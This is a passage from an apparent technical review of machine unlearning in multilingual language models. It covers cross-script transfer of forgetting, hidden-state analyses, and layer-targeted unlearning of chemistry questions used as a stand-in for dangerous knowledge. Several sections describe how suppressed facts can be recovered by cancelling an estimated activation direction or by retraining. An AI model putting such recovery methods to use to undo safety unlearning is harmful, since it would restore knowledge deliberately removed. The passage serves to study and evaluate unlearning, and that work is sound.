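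The effect wasn't limited to this author or to one direction. Skow and colleagues did 16 runs, covering two model families, two random seeds, two methods and both scripts for the unlearning questions, and tested 318 facts. The logarithm of the answer's probability fell further when the test questions used the same script as the unlearning questions, by 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU. These differences correspond to factors of about 420 and 3,900 in probability.

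Such large factors can exaggerate the practical difference. A fall from 0.001 to 0.000001 adds another factor of 1,000, even though the model already had almost no chance of giving the answer. The Abera example shows that the difference can matter, but the averages don't show how often a fact survives as completely as that one.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the 91% removal when only the question changed language. It would be odd if forgetting taught with Hindi questions usually extended to Spanish questions but not to Hindi questions in another script. Shorter training may explain part of the discrepancy. Every run in the script experiment stopped after 100 updates, whereas the runs behind the 91% figure could continue until forgetting in the taught language was nearly complete, up to a limit of 400 updates.

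### Different wordings in English

A question can be reworded without changing its language or script. In an example from Skow and colleagues, a model must name an author from a birthplace and date of birth. After unlearning, the correct answer had a probability of 0.827 when the prompt was a direct request and 0.621 when it was a question with the details in a different order. Both figures were measured after unlearning, so they don't show which wording's probability fell more. Both are high, so the model could still access this fact with either wording.

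They compared types of rewording by counting how often each gave the correct answer a higher probability than another type did for the same question. A type that made no difference would win 50% of these comparisons. After unlearning with SimNPO, rewordings with a different modal verb construction won most often in all three model families, with an average of 67.6%.

But the same type had won 77.7% of comparisons before unlearning. These questions were apparently easier for the models to begin with, and unlearning reduced that advantage. Across the nine types that could be ranked, win rates ranged from 37.3% to 77.7% before unlearning and from 41.7% to 67.6% afterwards. Some types, such as those that rearrange clauses, had higher win rates after unlearning, but only by 4 to 7 percentage points. So wording affects how much access remains, but most of the ranking reflects how the models responded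 to different wordings before unlearning. This is much weaker evidence that unlearning blocks a particular route to a fact than the Hindi result, where the model lost access through the script used for unlearning.

### Hindi and Chinese with a different unlearning method

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found much more forgetting across scripts. They translated TOFU into several languages, including Hindi and Chinese, and also romanized the Hindi and Chinese versions. Their method removes directions from the weights instead of training against particular answers.

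They report TOFU's p-value for the comparison with the retain-only model, so higher is better. (They say the comparison is with the original model, but the original models mostly score close to zero, which makes sense only if the comparison is with the retain-only one.) They count values above 0.1 as successful forgetting, a stricter threshold than TOFU's 0.05. The table omits Mixtral, which failed even when unlearning and testing both used Chinese characters.

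| Model and language | Unlearned and asked in native script | Unlearned in native script, asked in romanized form | Unlearned in romanized form, asked in native script | Unlearned and asked in romanized form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Hindi | 0.154 | 0.090 | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Llama 4, Hindi | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.085 | 0.267 |
| Aya 23, Hindi | 0.194 | 0.156 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Aya 23, Chinese | 0.124 | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.184 |
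| Magistral, Chinese | 0.181 | 0.092 | 0.127 | 0.219 |

Six of the ten cross-script results pass the 0.1 threshold, and all ten would pass at 0.05. (For Llama 4, another of Lizzo and Heck's tables gives 0.285 instead of 0.085, so one of the two figures appears to be a misprint.) Forgetting therefore transferred between scripts in both directions, though usually less completely than within one script. They conclude that a model stores facts mainly in a shared space, with some components tied to a particular script.

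Unlearning also carried over better between English and romanized Hindi than between English and Devanagari. After Aya 23 unlearned the facts in English, the p-value was 0.040 for questions in Devanagari and 0.149 for questions in romanized Hindi. On English questions, it was 0.008 after unlearning in Devanagari and 0.134 after unlearning in romanized Hindi. The same ordering holds in all five rows of the table. The spelling of names may again be the reason, since "Kalkidan Abera" looks much the same in English and romanized Hindi.

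These experiments don't directly contradict Skow and colleagues' result. A p-value indicates whether a test can detect a difference, not how much of a fact remains. The romanized datasets also include romanized answers, so the script changed in both the input and the output. Some of the forgetting may also be general damage. After unlearning in romanized Hindi, Aya 23's overall performance score in Devanagari fell from 0.393 to 0.315, almost the same as after unlearning in Devanagari (0.319). Still, the contrast suggests that the unlearning method may confine forgetting to one script even when the model's knowledge is shared across scripts.

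### Does each script have its own store?

Another possible explanation for the Hindi result is that the model keeps partly separate copies of a fact for each script. Unlearning with romanized questions would then delete the romanized copy and leave the Devanagari copy intact. Under the shared-store account, unlearning would only block access to the fact through romanized questions.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, supply the main evidence for such a division. They identified the neurons and features that respond mainly to one language, first with text in its native script and then with a romanized version. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, where 1 means identical. It rose in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, but only to about 0.3.

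However, this method selects only language-specific units. It would exclude a unit that stored a fact for Hindi, English and Russian, because that unit would respond to all three. A model could therefore use different language-specific units for two scripts and still reach every fact through either script.

Romanized Hindi may also be a poor test case. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, points out that models rarely see the kind of automatically romanized text that such studies use. Changing the script therefore also makes the text unnatural. The Abera question, with its marks for long vowels, has the same problem. Serbian avoids this problem because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other without loss.

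Karne compared the features active in Gemma-3-27B for 300 sentences. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.73, higher than the 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase. Karne's earlier *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) found that the overlap between the scripts grows with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.65 in the largest, although the scripts share no tokens.

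Individual features are less dependable than these averages suggest. Karne selected features that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described a meaning. They failed to respond to the Serbian version up to four times as often as to an English rewording, and up to 1.35 times as often when the Serbian was in Cyrillic rather than Latin script. If unlearning attaches a suppression signal to such features, the signal could fail in a less familiar script even though the fact is shared across scripts.

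Patching experiments in *RomanLens* (2025) by Saji, Husain and colleagues also suggest that native and romanized scripts share concept representations. When they copied a word's representation from a translation prompt, its concept transferred about equally well from native and romanized text. In *The Latin Substrate* (2026), Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues found that the choice of output script depends on separate components near the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the activity of just five attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) from a Devanagari run into a romanized one made the model write in Devanagari in every test.

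All this concerns concepts and script choice, but a model can share concepts and still store facts twice. Gaber and colleagues used two copies of English that were identical except for their tokens, in effect one language in two scripts, and facts hardly passed between them. Facts probably pass more easily between real scripts because real text contains links between them, such as pages that print a name in both.

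### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

One test changes a fact instead of erasing it. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) edited models to give a particular wrong answer in one language, then checked whether the same wrong answer appeared in others. Models with 7 billion parameters often answered consistently in two languages even though an edit in one did not carry over to the other. When BLOOM answered correctly in one language, it also answered correctly in a language with a different script 36% of the time, but edits carried over between such languages only 8.4% of the time. Sharing was greatest among languages with the same script. *ECLeKTic* (2025) reports a similar script effect in how well Gemini 2.0 Pro transfers knowledge between languages.

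Both studies compare different languages, so they don't separate the effect of script from that of shared names and vocabulary. *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026), which examines models that process images and text, adds that gaps between scripts can come from uneven training data or from tokenizers that handle one script badly. Editing a fact with Serbian questions in Cyrillic and testing it with the same questions in Latin script would control for language and vocabulary, though not for the amount of training text. If the edited, wrong answer appeared in both scripts, a shared store would be very likely. If it appeared only in Cyrillic, the result would be ambiguous, because the edit might respond only to the way Cyrillic questions reach a shared store.

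Copying hidden states could help with this ambiguity, but only if the copy excludes information about the script. The complete hidden state from a Devanagari question might include a signal that selects a Devanagari store. Gurgurov and colleagues switched a model's output script by moving its hidden states along a single direction per layer, which mostly preserved the meaning, so it may be possible to copy the meaning without the script.

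It also matters which scripts the model learned the fact in. Romanized Hindi isn't among the 174 language and script combinations in Skow and colleagues' benchmark, so their models presumably learned about Abera without any romanized Hindi text. Unless the initial probability of 0.538 was mostly guesswork, the models must have answered the romanized question using knowledge learned in another form, so a blocked route is a better explanation here than a deleted romanized copy. But a model that read about a real person in both Serbian scripts during pretraining could have formed two copies, and the same test result could then mean that unlearning had deleted one of them.

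## Which layers does ordinary unlearning change?

Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO usually let training change any layer, so researchers have to compare the model before and after unlearning to find which layers changed. They mostly compare hidden states, which show where an effect appears but not always where it began. A hidden state depends on all the weights before it, so a difference at layer 20 can come from a change in that layer or from small changes in many earlier ones.

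### Comparing hidden states before and after

Xiang and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The untaught version had never seen the TOFU authors, the fine-tuned version had learned about all of them, and the unlearned version had then been trained to forget two of them. The researchers gave each version the questions about those two authors and recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token after every layer.

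They used these states in two ways. Within one version, they measured the cosine similarity between the states for an English question and for its translation. They also kept the question and its language fixed and compared two versions of the model:

$$s_\ell=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i),\;h_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here x_i is one of the n questions and h_ℓ is its state after layer ℓ. A value near 1 means unlearning has hardly changed the direction of the states at that layer.

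As a baseline, Xiang and colleagues measured the similarity of unrelated questions in the untaught model. This similarity was also high, so they interpret only differences between layers and between versions, not the absolute values.

In the model that had learned the facts in English, a question and its translation had similar states through most of the network. Their similarity fell sharply near the output, where the model prepares an answer in a particular language, but it fell less when the model was instructed to answer in English. After unlearning in English, the similarity was almost unchanged in the early and middle layers and changed clearly only in the late ones.

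Comparing the model versions showed the same pattern. For about the first two-thirds of the layers, the fine-tuned and unlearned versions' states for the same question pointed in nearly the same direction, and then they diverged. This happened in each of the five languages when the model had learned and unlearned the facts in that language, although similarity dropped somewhat more in the early layers for Chinese.

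Some late divergence is unavoidable because the last hidden state determines the next token. A model that used to name a genre and now outputs "I don't know" must have a different last state. The strong similarity between the states before this divergence is more informative.

High similarity can still hide the loss of a fact. Suppose a state is (10, 1), where 10 stands for everything the model represents about the question and 1 for the author's genre. Deleting the genre gives (10, 0), but the cosine similarity between the two states is still 0.995. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity doesn't directly measure whether a model retrieves a fact.

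Comparing states at the last token also favours finding changes in late layers. A model first assembles information about a subject at the subject's own tokens, so a change at the name "Montenegro" would show in the last token's state only after attention had copied the result there. Comparing states at the author's name would test whether the change starts in earlier layers.

### Signs of earlier change

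Xiang and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each language and layer, they pooled the states from all three versions and plotted them along the top two directions. For Chinese questions, the fine-tuned and unlearned states formed clearly separate clusters by layer 10, long before the late layers. For the other four languages, these states mostly stayed in one broad cluster, though the two states for any given question were still some distance apart.

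To measure these shifts, Xiang and colleagues split the change in each question's state into two parts:

$$\Delta_i = g + \varepsilon_i$$

The vector g is the average change over all questions, and ε_i is the part of the change specific to question i. For most languages, the length of g stayed roughly constant from the first layers to the last. The average length of the whole change was small in the early and middle layers and grew sharply near the output.

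Changes in late layers can't affect earlier states, so if g is already present in the first layers, unlearning must have changed something there. The average of a set of vectors can't be longer than their average length, so g must be small in the early layers and therefore small throughout. Most of the late divergence is specific to individual questions. Chinese was again the exception, as g was larger between about layers 8 and 18. "Unlearning acts late" is therefore a fair summary for the other four languages but not for Chinese.

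Xiang and colleagues also argue that successful unlearning should return the model's states to those of the untaught model. Instead, the unlearned and untaught states are separate from the earliest layers onward, and the unlearned model is about as far from the untaught one as the fine-tuned model is. They take this as a sign that the knowledge remains in a reorganised or suppressed form.

This is weak evidence, because the untaught model is the wrong standard. It was never trained on the 198 authors whose facts the unlearned model should retain, or on the style of TOFU's answers. A retain-only model would differ from it for the same reasons, so without comparing against one, we can't tell how far the unlearned states are from where they should be.

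### One suppression direction for several languages

An intervention gives much better evidence that the facts survive. If unlearning adds a similar signal to the states for every forgotten question, researchers should be able to estimate that signal from other authors and cancel it. Xiang and colleagues made a second copy of the fine-tuned model forget some of the authors it was meant to keep, and recorded how this changed the states for English questions about them. The average change gave them a direction, which they counteracted in the original unlearned model, without further training, while it answered questions about the two authors it had forgotten.

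This restored about half of the lost performance in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma2-9B. Performance improved in all five languages, although the direction came only from English questions. A direction estimated from Chinese questions also worked in Qwen, with recovery scores from 38% for Russian to 68% for English. In Gemma, the same procedure recovered 42% to 81% after gradient ascent or NPO, depending on the language. Neither of these methods trains the model to say "I don't know", so the signal can't consist only of a learned refusal.

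The direction came from questions about other people, so it contained nothing about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or genres. If the model then names the right birthplace, it either guessed or still has the information in its weights. Guessing probably explains only a small part of the recovery, since Qwen models had scored at most 16 out of 100 when answering in a language other than the one in which they had learned the facts. Applying the same intervention to a retain-only model would show how much guessing contributes.

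As a control, Xiang and colleagues replaced the estimated direction with random ones. These produced only small, inconsistent gains, so disturbing the model arbitrarily isn't enough. However, they applied the random directions at the strength chosen for the estimated one, which may slightly exaggerate the difference.

They chose that strength because it worked best on the forget set itself, in order to estimate the most that someone with access to the model's internals could recover. The figures of 50% and 90% are therefore upper bounds for this technique, and someone who didn't already have the answers would probably recover less.

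It is unclear whether unlearning removed the half of the facts that Qwen did not recover. Some may instead be suppressed in ways this test doesn't detect, because most of the late change was specific to individual questions and an average direction can't cancel that part.

### Why transfer doesn't prove removal

Unlearning in English made a Qwen model lose facts it had learned only in Turkish. Damage to a store shared by both languages could explain this loss, but so could a suppression signal triggered by the shared representation of the author. Forgetting that carries over to another language therefore doesn't, on its own, show that unlearning has erased a shared fact.

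In the toy model, too, damage to W and a decline signal silence the same four routes. Transfer shows that unlearning has affected something the languages share, but this may be the recognition of the author rather than the stored fact. Lizzo and Heck plausibly reason that forgetting may carry over if languages store a fact in overlapping weights, but transfer doesn't establish that they do. General damage can also produce transfer, as in Shao and colleagues' experiments, where models lost facts they were supposed to keep as well.

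Xiang and colleagues describe unlearning's effect on the shared space in two ways that are hard to reconcile. When they discuss answering a question in a different language, they say that unlearning in the question's language disrupts the shared space and so harms the other language. But after comparing hidden states, they conclude that unlearning leaves the space largely intact.

A suppression signal reconciles the two descriptions, neither of which is enough by itself. Unlearning can leave the author and the facts represented as before while changing how the model responds to them. If unlearning had changed only how the model puts answers into English, the Turkish answers would have survived, as they would after damage to D_en. Cancelling one direction wouldn't have brought the shared facts back if unlearning had destroyed them. The signal may also grow strong only in late layers and still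 affect several languages, so a late change isn't necessarily language-specific.

Unlearning in English lowered the five-language model's Chinese score by only 8 points, although a shared signal would seem to make forgetting carry over to every language. This is possibly because languages share the signal but not everything that triggers it, such as the spelling of the author's name. The steering experiment doesn't test this explanation, since it cancels the signal without showing what activates it.

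The model may already have had a shared way of representing what it doesn't know. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to separate questions with a true premise from questions with a false one, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" The classifiers used the hidden states of several models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained each classifier on one layer and one language, then tested it on the others.

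In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifiers transferred between languages worst at layer 3, best at layer 19, and less well in the final layers. Even at layer 19, a classifier trained on English was 89% accurate in English but only 79% accurate in Khmer. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern for questions about real and invented entities. Unlearning might use this distinction by making the model treat a forgotten author as unknown. This is speculation, since they did not study unlearning, and a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use.

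### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

Work on single languages had already pointed to the late layers. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, asked which part of each layer carries the effect. An MLP can be written as a sum over its units:

$$\text{MLP}(h)=\sum_j m_j(h)\,v_j$$

The value vector v_j is a fixed set of weights, and the coefficient m_j(h) determines how much of it the model adds for a given hidden state h. A common view is that value vectors hold facts and coefficients select them. Suppose one unit has a coefficient of 1 for Montenegro and a value vector that adds 3 to the score for historical fiction. Reducing either number to 0 removes the unit's effect on that score, but only changing the value vector alters the stored content.

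They made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using DPO and gradient difference. Unlike the TOFU facts, the models had learned these concepts in pretraining. They then restored one kind of component at a time, in five neighbouring layers, and measured how far the model's output scores returned to their original values. A recovery score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means a complete return.

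| What they restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | above 0.3 |
| MLP coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak |

Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods change how the model retrieves stored knowledge, mainly through the last layers' coefficients, and leave the knowledge itself intact. They also found that the model's answers to unrelated questions drifted as unlearning progressed, as one would expect if the methods affect retrieval in general.

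The evidence for intact storage is less direct than the table suggests. The restored coefficients come from the original model's run, and near the output they carry much of its answer, so they could bring that answer back even if unlearning had deleted the fact in the middle layers. The high score from restoring them does show that the late value vectors still work. Restoring a value vector has no effect while its coefficient is 0, so the near-zero score from that test doesn't prove that the vector was undamaged. Xiang and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it inserts nothing from the original model's answers to the forgotten questions.

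### What the late layers contribute

Changing late layers matters less for removal if earlier layers have already determined the model's answer. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on all the TOFU authors and a retain-only model trained without 5% of them. While the retain-only model processed text about the omitted authors, they replaced its hidden state at one layer with the other model's state for the same text.

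Without the copied state, the retain-only model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, since many words in an answer are easy to guess. With it, the model predicted all of them. Its later layers had never learned these facts, so the copied state must already have determined the answer. Kim and colleagues distinguish forming an answer from its readout, in which the remaining layers turn the finished state into a word.

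The layer at which formation ended varied widely from token to token. A change confined to the layers after that point would leave the fact fully formed. But Xiang and colleagues' curve is averaged over 40 questions, so it can't show whether the divergence begins before or after that point for any particular fact.

### Is ordinary unlearning always shallow?

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned this kind of test into a score. They copied states into the fully taught model and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. For each layer, they compared the fall caused by the unlearned model's state with the fall caused by the retain-only model's state:

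$$r_\ell=\frac{\Delta_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_\ell^{\text{retain-only}}}$$

They limited this ratio to between 0 and 1 and averaged it over the layers that encode the fact, giving more weight to layers where the retain-only state did more harm. A score of 0 means the fully taught model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's states. A score of 1 means it recovers the fact no better than it would from the states of a model that never learned it.

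They also tested how well different measures distinguish 30 small Llama models that had learned the forget set from 30 that had not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their own measure reached 0.971, while CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of two models' hidden states, reached only 0.648. Xiang and colleagues compute cosine similarity question by question, so the CKA result doesn't apply exactly to their measure, but it is a reason not to treat similarity as a measure of knowledge.

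The logit lens did better on average (0.927) but could fail badly on individual facts. One unlearned model had learned through DPO to refuse questions whose answers included "historical fiction". According to the lens, the fact was gone from layers 7 to 13 of 16. But when Lee and colleagues copied the states from those layers into the fully taught model, that model still recovered most of the answer's probability. The overall erasure score was 0.80 with the lens and 0.21 with copying.

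Other results suggest that ordinary unlearning is not always shallow. For the best configuration of each method, the average depth score was 0.52 for gradient difference, 0.62 for NPO, 0.69 for DPO with refusals and 0.74 for SimNPO. Changing NPO's training settings raised its score by another 0.20. Fine-tuning on refusals scored only 0.25. In one such model, yes/no questions scored 0.62 and every other type scored below 0.05. These experiments used a model with one billion parameters and a forget set of 10%, so unlearning may have had to change more than it did in Xiang and colleagues' experiments with two authors.

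A high depth score doesn't prove removal either. In the toy model, the unlearned state (3, 0, 5) contains both the fact (the 3) and the signal to decline (the 5). With the usual softmax, the original state (3, 0, 0) gives "historical fiction" a probability of 0.91. Copying in the unlearned state lowers this to 0.12, while a retain-only state of (0, 0, 0) lowers it only to 0.33. The depth score would be 1, even though the fact is still there. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a fact remains than a high score is that it is gone.

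### How the amount of unlearning matters

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared single and repeated requests to forget. After one request, the hidden states of Yi-6B were almost unchanged at every layer, with slightly larger changes in the earliest and last layers. Briefly retraining the model on the forget set largely restored its accuracy.

Repeated unlearning requests produced much larger changes. After 100 requests with gradient ascent, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and retraining brought it back to 80.0%. At six times the learning rate, accuracy fell to 0% and recovered only to 2.1%. In that case, the hidden states shifted strongly across many layers, and retraining did not reverse the shift.

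This was hardly successful unlearning, because accuracy on the retain set also fell to 0% and recovered only to 1.8%. The model had lost its general abilities along with the targeted knowledge, which shows that a deep change can remove more than intended. The recoveries are weaker evidence of suppression than the steering results, since retraining on the forget set can reteach the material. Xu and colleagues found that retraining on other data restored performance more slowly.

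The pattern across layers also depends on the model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) tracks the unlearning loss at each layer while models are trained to stop producing toxic text. Late layers generally changed most, but the direction of change differed between models. In Olmo3-7B, the loss rose sharply in late layers and fell elsewhere, while in Llama3.1-8B it rose in earlier layers and fell in the middle and late ones. Toxicity is a broad property of text, so these patterns may not hold for individual facts, but they are a reason not to reuse one model's layer numbers for another.

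## What happens when unlearning may change only early, middle or late layers?

Ordinary unlearning can change every layer, so it doesn't show what changing one part of the network would do alone. A more direct test is to run the unlearning with all weights frozen except those of one layer, then repeat it with a different layer. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, ran this test in several languages. They conclude that the change belongs in a middle region that the languages share. On their account, earlier changes ruin the model in languages that took no part in unlearning, and later changes achieve nothing. In their method, MUTE, they first look for the shared region and then unlearn in one layer of it. The results for their main model and method fit their conclusion well, but several of their other results don't.

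### Chemistry as the forget set

Li and colleagues used chemistry as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The forget set was 203 high-school chemistry questions from MMMLU, a professionally translated set of multiple-choice exam questions. The retain set was 2,000 questions on world history and law. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all of these questions in seven languages, which brought its average accuracy to about 75% in chemistry and 59% in history and law.

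Unlearning then used only the English, Spanish and Portuguese questions, with German, French, Hindi and Italian held out. The model had still been fine-tuned on the chemistry answers in those four languages, so it may have stored separate copies of the answers, unlike most models in the TOFU experiments.

Their main unlearning method was RMU, whose loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left\|h_\ell(x)-c\,u\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\left\|h_\ell(x)-h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}(x)\right\|^2$$

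Here h_ℓ(x) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and h_ℓ^frozen(x) is the same state in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector u is a random unit vector, fixed throughout training. The number c sets the target's length, and α sets the weight on the retain set.

Suppose the state for a chemistry question is (3, 0), u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10. The target is (6, 8), and the forgetting term is 3² + 8² = 73. The term is 0 only when the state is (6, 8). If the states for all chemistry questions end up there, the later layers receive the same vector for every question and cannot distinguish between them. The second term keeps the states for history and law questions where they were.

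The original RMU measures the loss at one layer and updates the weights of that layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues update only one layer.

### Finding the layers that languages share

To choose that layer, they calculate two scores from the hidden states of translated chemistry questions. The first is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether questions that resemble each other in one language also do so in another. For each language, they put the states of the n questions into a matrix H with one row per question. Multiplying H by its own transpose gives a table K, whose entries say how similar each pair of questions is. With L as the same table for a second language,

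$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\;\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC centres both tables by subtracting averages, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. CKA is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern. A layer's alignment score is its average CKA over all pairs of languages.

The other score, LRDS (short for Linguistic Regions Development Score), measures how far states cluster by language:

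$$\text{LRDS}=\text{average similarity}_{\,\text{same language}}-\text{average similarity}_{\,\text{different languages}}$$

Both averages use cosine similarity and cover only pairs of questions with different meanings. If two unrelated German questions have a similarity of 0.80, and a German question has a similarity of 0.70 with an unrelated French one, LRDS is 0.10. A value near 0 means sharing a language doesn't make states more alike.

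A layer belongs to the shared region if its alignment is at least the average over all layers and its LRDS is at most a chosen multiple of the lowest LRDS in the model. For Llama-3.1-8B the multiple is 2.5, and the region runs from layer 8 to layer 23 of 32. For RMU, Li and colleagues use the earliest layer in the region whose alignment is close to the peak, which is layer 9. They want the disruption to pass through as many later layers as possible, so that the model can't rebuild the concept.

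Neither score measures whether a question and its translation have similar states. Suppose two English questions have the states (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and their German translations have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The two languages have identical similarity tables, so CKA is 1. Every pair of unrelated questions has a similarity of 0, so LRDS is 0. Both scores are ideal, but an edit to the first two coordinates would not affect the German states. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, since Wu and colleagues found that translations have similar states in the middle layers. But the two scores alone don't establish that a change learned from English will carry over to German.

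The rule also involves judgement, because the researchers chose the multiple for each model by looking at the curves. They used 2.5 for Llama, 4.4 for BLOOM and 1.5 for Qwen. Lowering it to 2.0 for Llama shrinks the region to layers 8 to 17. For Qwen, a multiple of 1.0 should leave only the layer with the lowest LRDS, but their sensitivity analysis lists three layers, 19 to 21, so the published regions may not follow the formula exactly.

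### The main result

The table gives average accuracy after RMU changed a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show history and law accuracy separately for the languages used in unlearning and the held-out languages.

| Layer changed | Chemistry, all languages | History and law, all languages | History and law, source languages | History and law, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
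| None | 74.9% | 59.1% | 69.3% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 21.9% | 47.3% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 44.6% | 61.7% | 31.8% |
| 9 (chosen) | 1.3% | 54.7% | 65.3% | 46.8% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 67.3% | 49.8% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 59.1% | 69.3% | 51.5% |

Changing layer 9 or 16 made the model fail on chemistry in all seven languages and only slightly reduced its performance on history and law. Layer 16 did better than the chosen layer at both removing chemistry and preserving the other two subjects. With German, French and Italian as source languages, layer 9 gave almost the same averages (about 1% and 54%), so the result doesn't depend on including English.

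Unlearning at layer 2 mainly damaged the held-out languages. In Italian, accuracy on history and law fell from 62% to 0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to early layers encoding basic linguistic abilities that all languages need. The retain term probably matters as well, because it protects only English, Spanish and Portuguese text. German history questions may be similar enough to English ones at layer 9 to benefit from this protection, but too different at layer 2. Training at layer 2 would then push German text towards the random vector whatever its subject. This would also explain why chemistry seemed to be forgotten so completely in the held-out languages, since the model had stopped answering almost everything in them. Shao and colleagues saw a milder form of the same imbalance with NPO, where the retain term protected only the language of unlearning.

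An accuracy of 1% is also too low to count as successful unlearning in the strict sense. A model that picked among four options at random would score about 25%. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored only 6% in chemistry and 2% in history and law, so the scoring evidently also requires an answer in the right form. A retain-only model, fine-tuned on history and law alone, would have learned that form and could at least guess. The study has no such model. What it shows is that the unlearned model no longer gives usable answers to chemistry questions, which is what one would expect if their states have become noise. (The researchers also read the hidden states with the logit lens and take the result as evidence of removal, a claim that needs separate treatment.)

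### SimNPO and SLUG in a single layer

If early layers were simply the wrong place for a change, other unlearning methods should cause the same collapse there. Li and colleagues tested two. The first is SimNPO, with the loss

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, |y| is the length of the answer in tokens, and β and γ are constants. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes less likely. Unlike RMU's loss, it does not directly constrain the hidden state at any particular layer. Training backpropagates the gradient from the output through the network but updates only the chosen layer's weights.

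The other method is SLUG, which takes a single large step instead of many small ones. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, developed it for models that process images or images and text. In the adapted version, the step raises the loss on chemistry and lowers the loss on history and law:

$$\theta_\ell\leftarrow\theta_\ell+\lambda\left(\nabla L_{\text{forget}}-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

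It changes only the attention weights of the chosen layer. The averages for Llama were:

| Layer changed | SimNPO, chemistry | SimNPO, history and law | SLUG, chemistry | SLUG, history and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.1% | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 55.3% | not tested | not tested |
| 3 | 0.6% | 60.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 9 | 0.0% | 58.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 57.7% | 41.9% | 35.7% |
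| 20 | not tested | not tested | 35.4% | 31.4% |
| 30 | 68.9% | 58.1% | 75.0% | 59.7% |

With SimNPO, changing the early layers worked about as well as changing the chosen one. Changing layer 3 left 0.6% in chemistry and preserved more history and law than changing layer 9. In the held-out languages, average accuracy on history and law was 46.5% whether the change was at layer 2 or layer 9. The collapse at layer 2 therefore comes from RMU and its settings, and a gentler change to early layers can avoid it. RMU replaces the whole state with noise, and 30 later layers depend on the state at layer 2. SimNPO can stop as soon as the answer is unlikely.

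The SimNPO results are harder to interpret because training probably also included the history and law questions, although the published loss has no term for them. In Spanish, accuracy on these questions rose from 66% to 75% after a change at layer 9.

The results with SLUG give the region little support. Layer 9 lies inside it, but changing that layer destroyed everything, just as changing layer 3 did. SLUG's rule is to choose the deepest layer in the region, layer 23, but the experiments used layer 20. Changing that layer reduced the model's chemistry score by 53% and its history and law score by 47%, so the forgetting was barely selective. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the single step is too aggressive and needs further constraints.

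All three methods agree about layer 30, where chemistry survived almost intact.

### Qwen and BLOOM

Li and colleagues repeated the RMU experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-7b1 in eight, again with English, Spanish and Portuguese as the source languages. They summarise each model with one early, one chosen and one late layer, but their detailed results include others:

| Model and region | Layer changed | Chemistry | History and law |
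|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 19–24 | None | 42.6% | 14.8% |
| | 2 | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| | 12 | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| | 15 | 28.2% | 13.3% |
| | 19 (chosen) | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| | 23 | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| BLOOM, 5–22 | None | 14.3% | 7.8% |
| | 2 | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| | 5 (chosen) | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| | 15 | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| | 29 | 12.9% | 7.9% |

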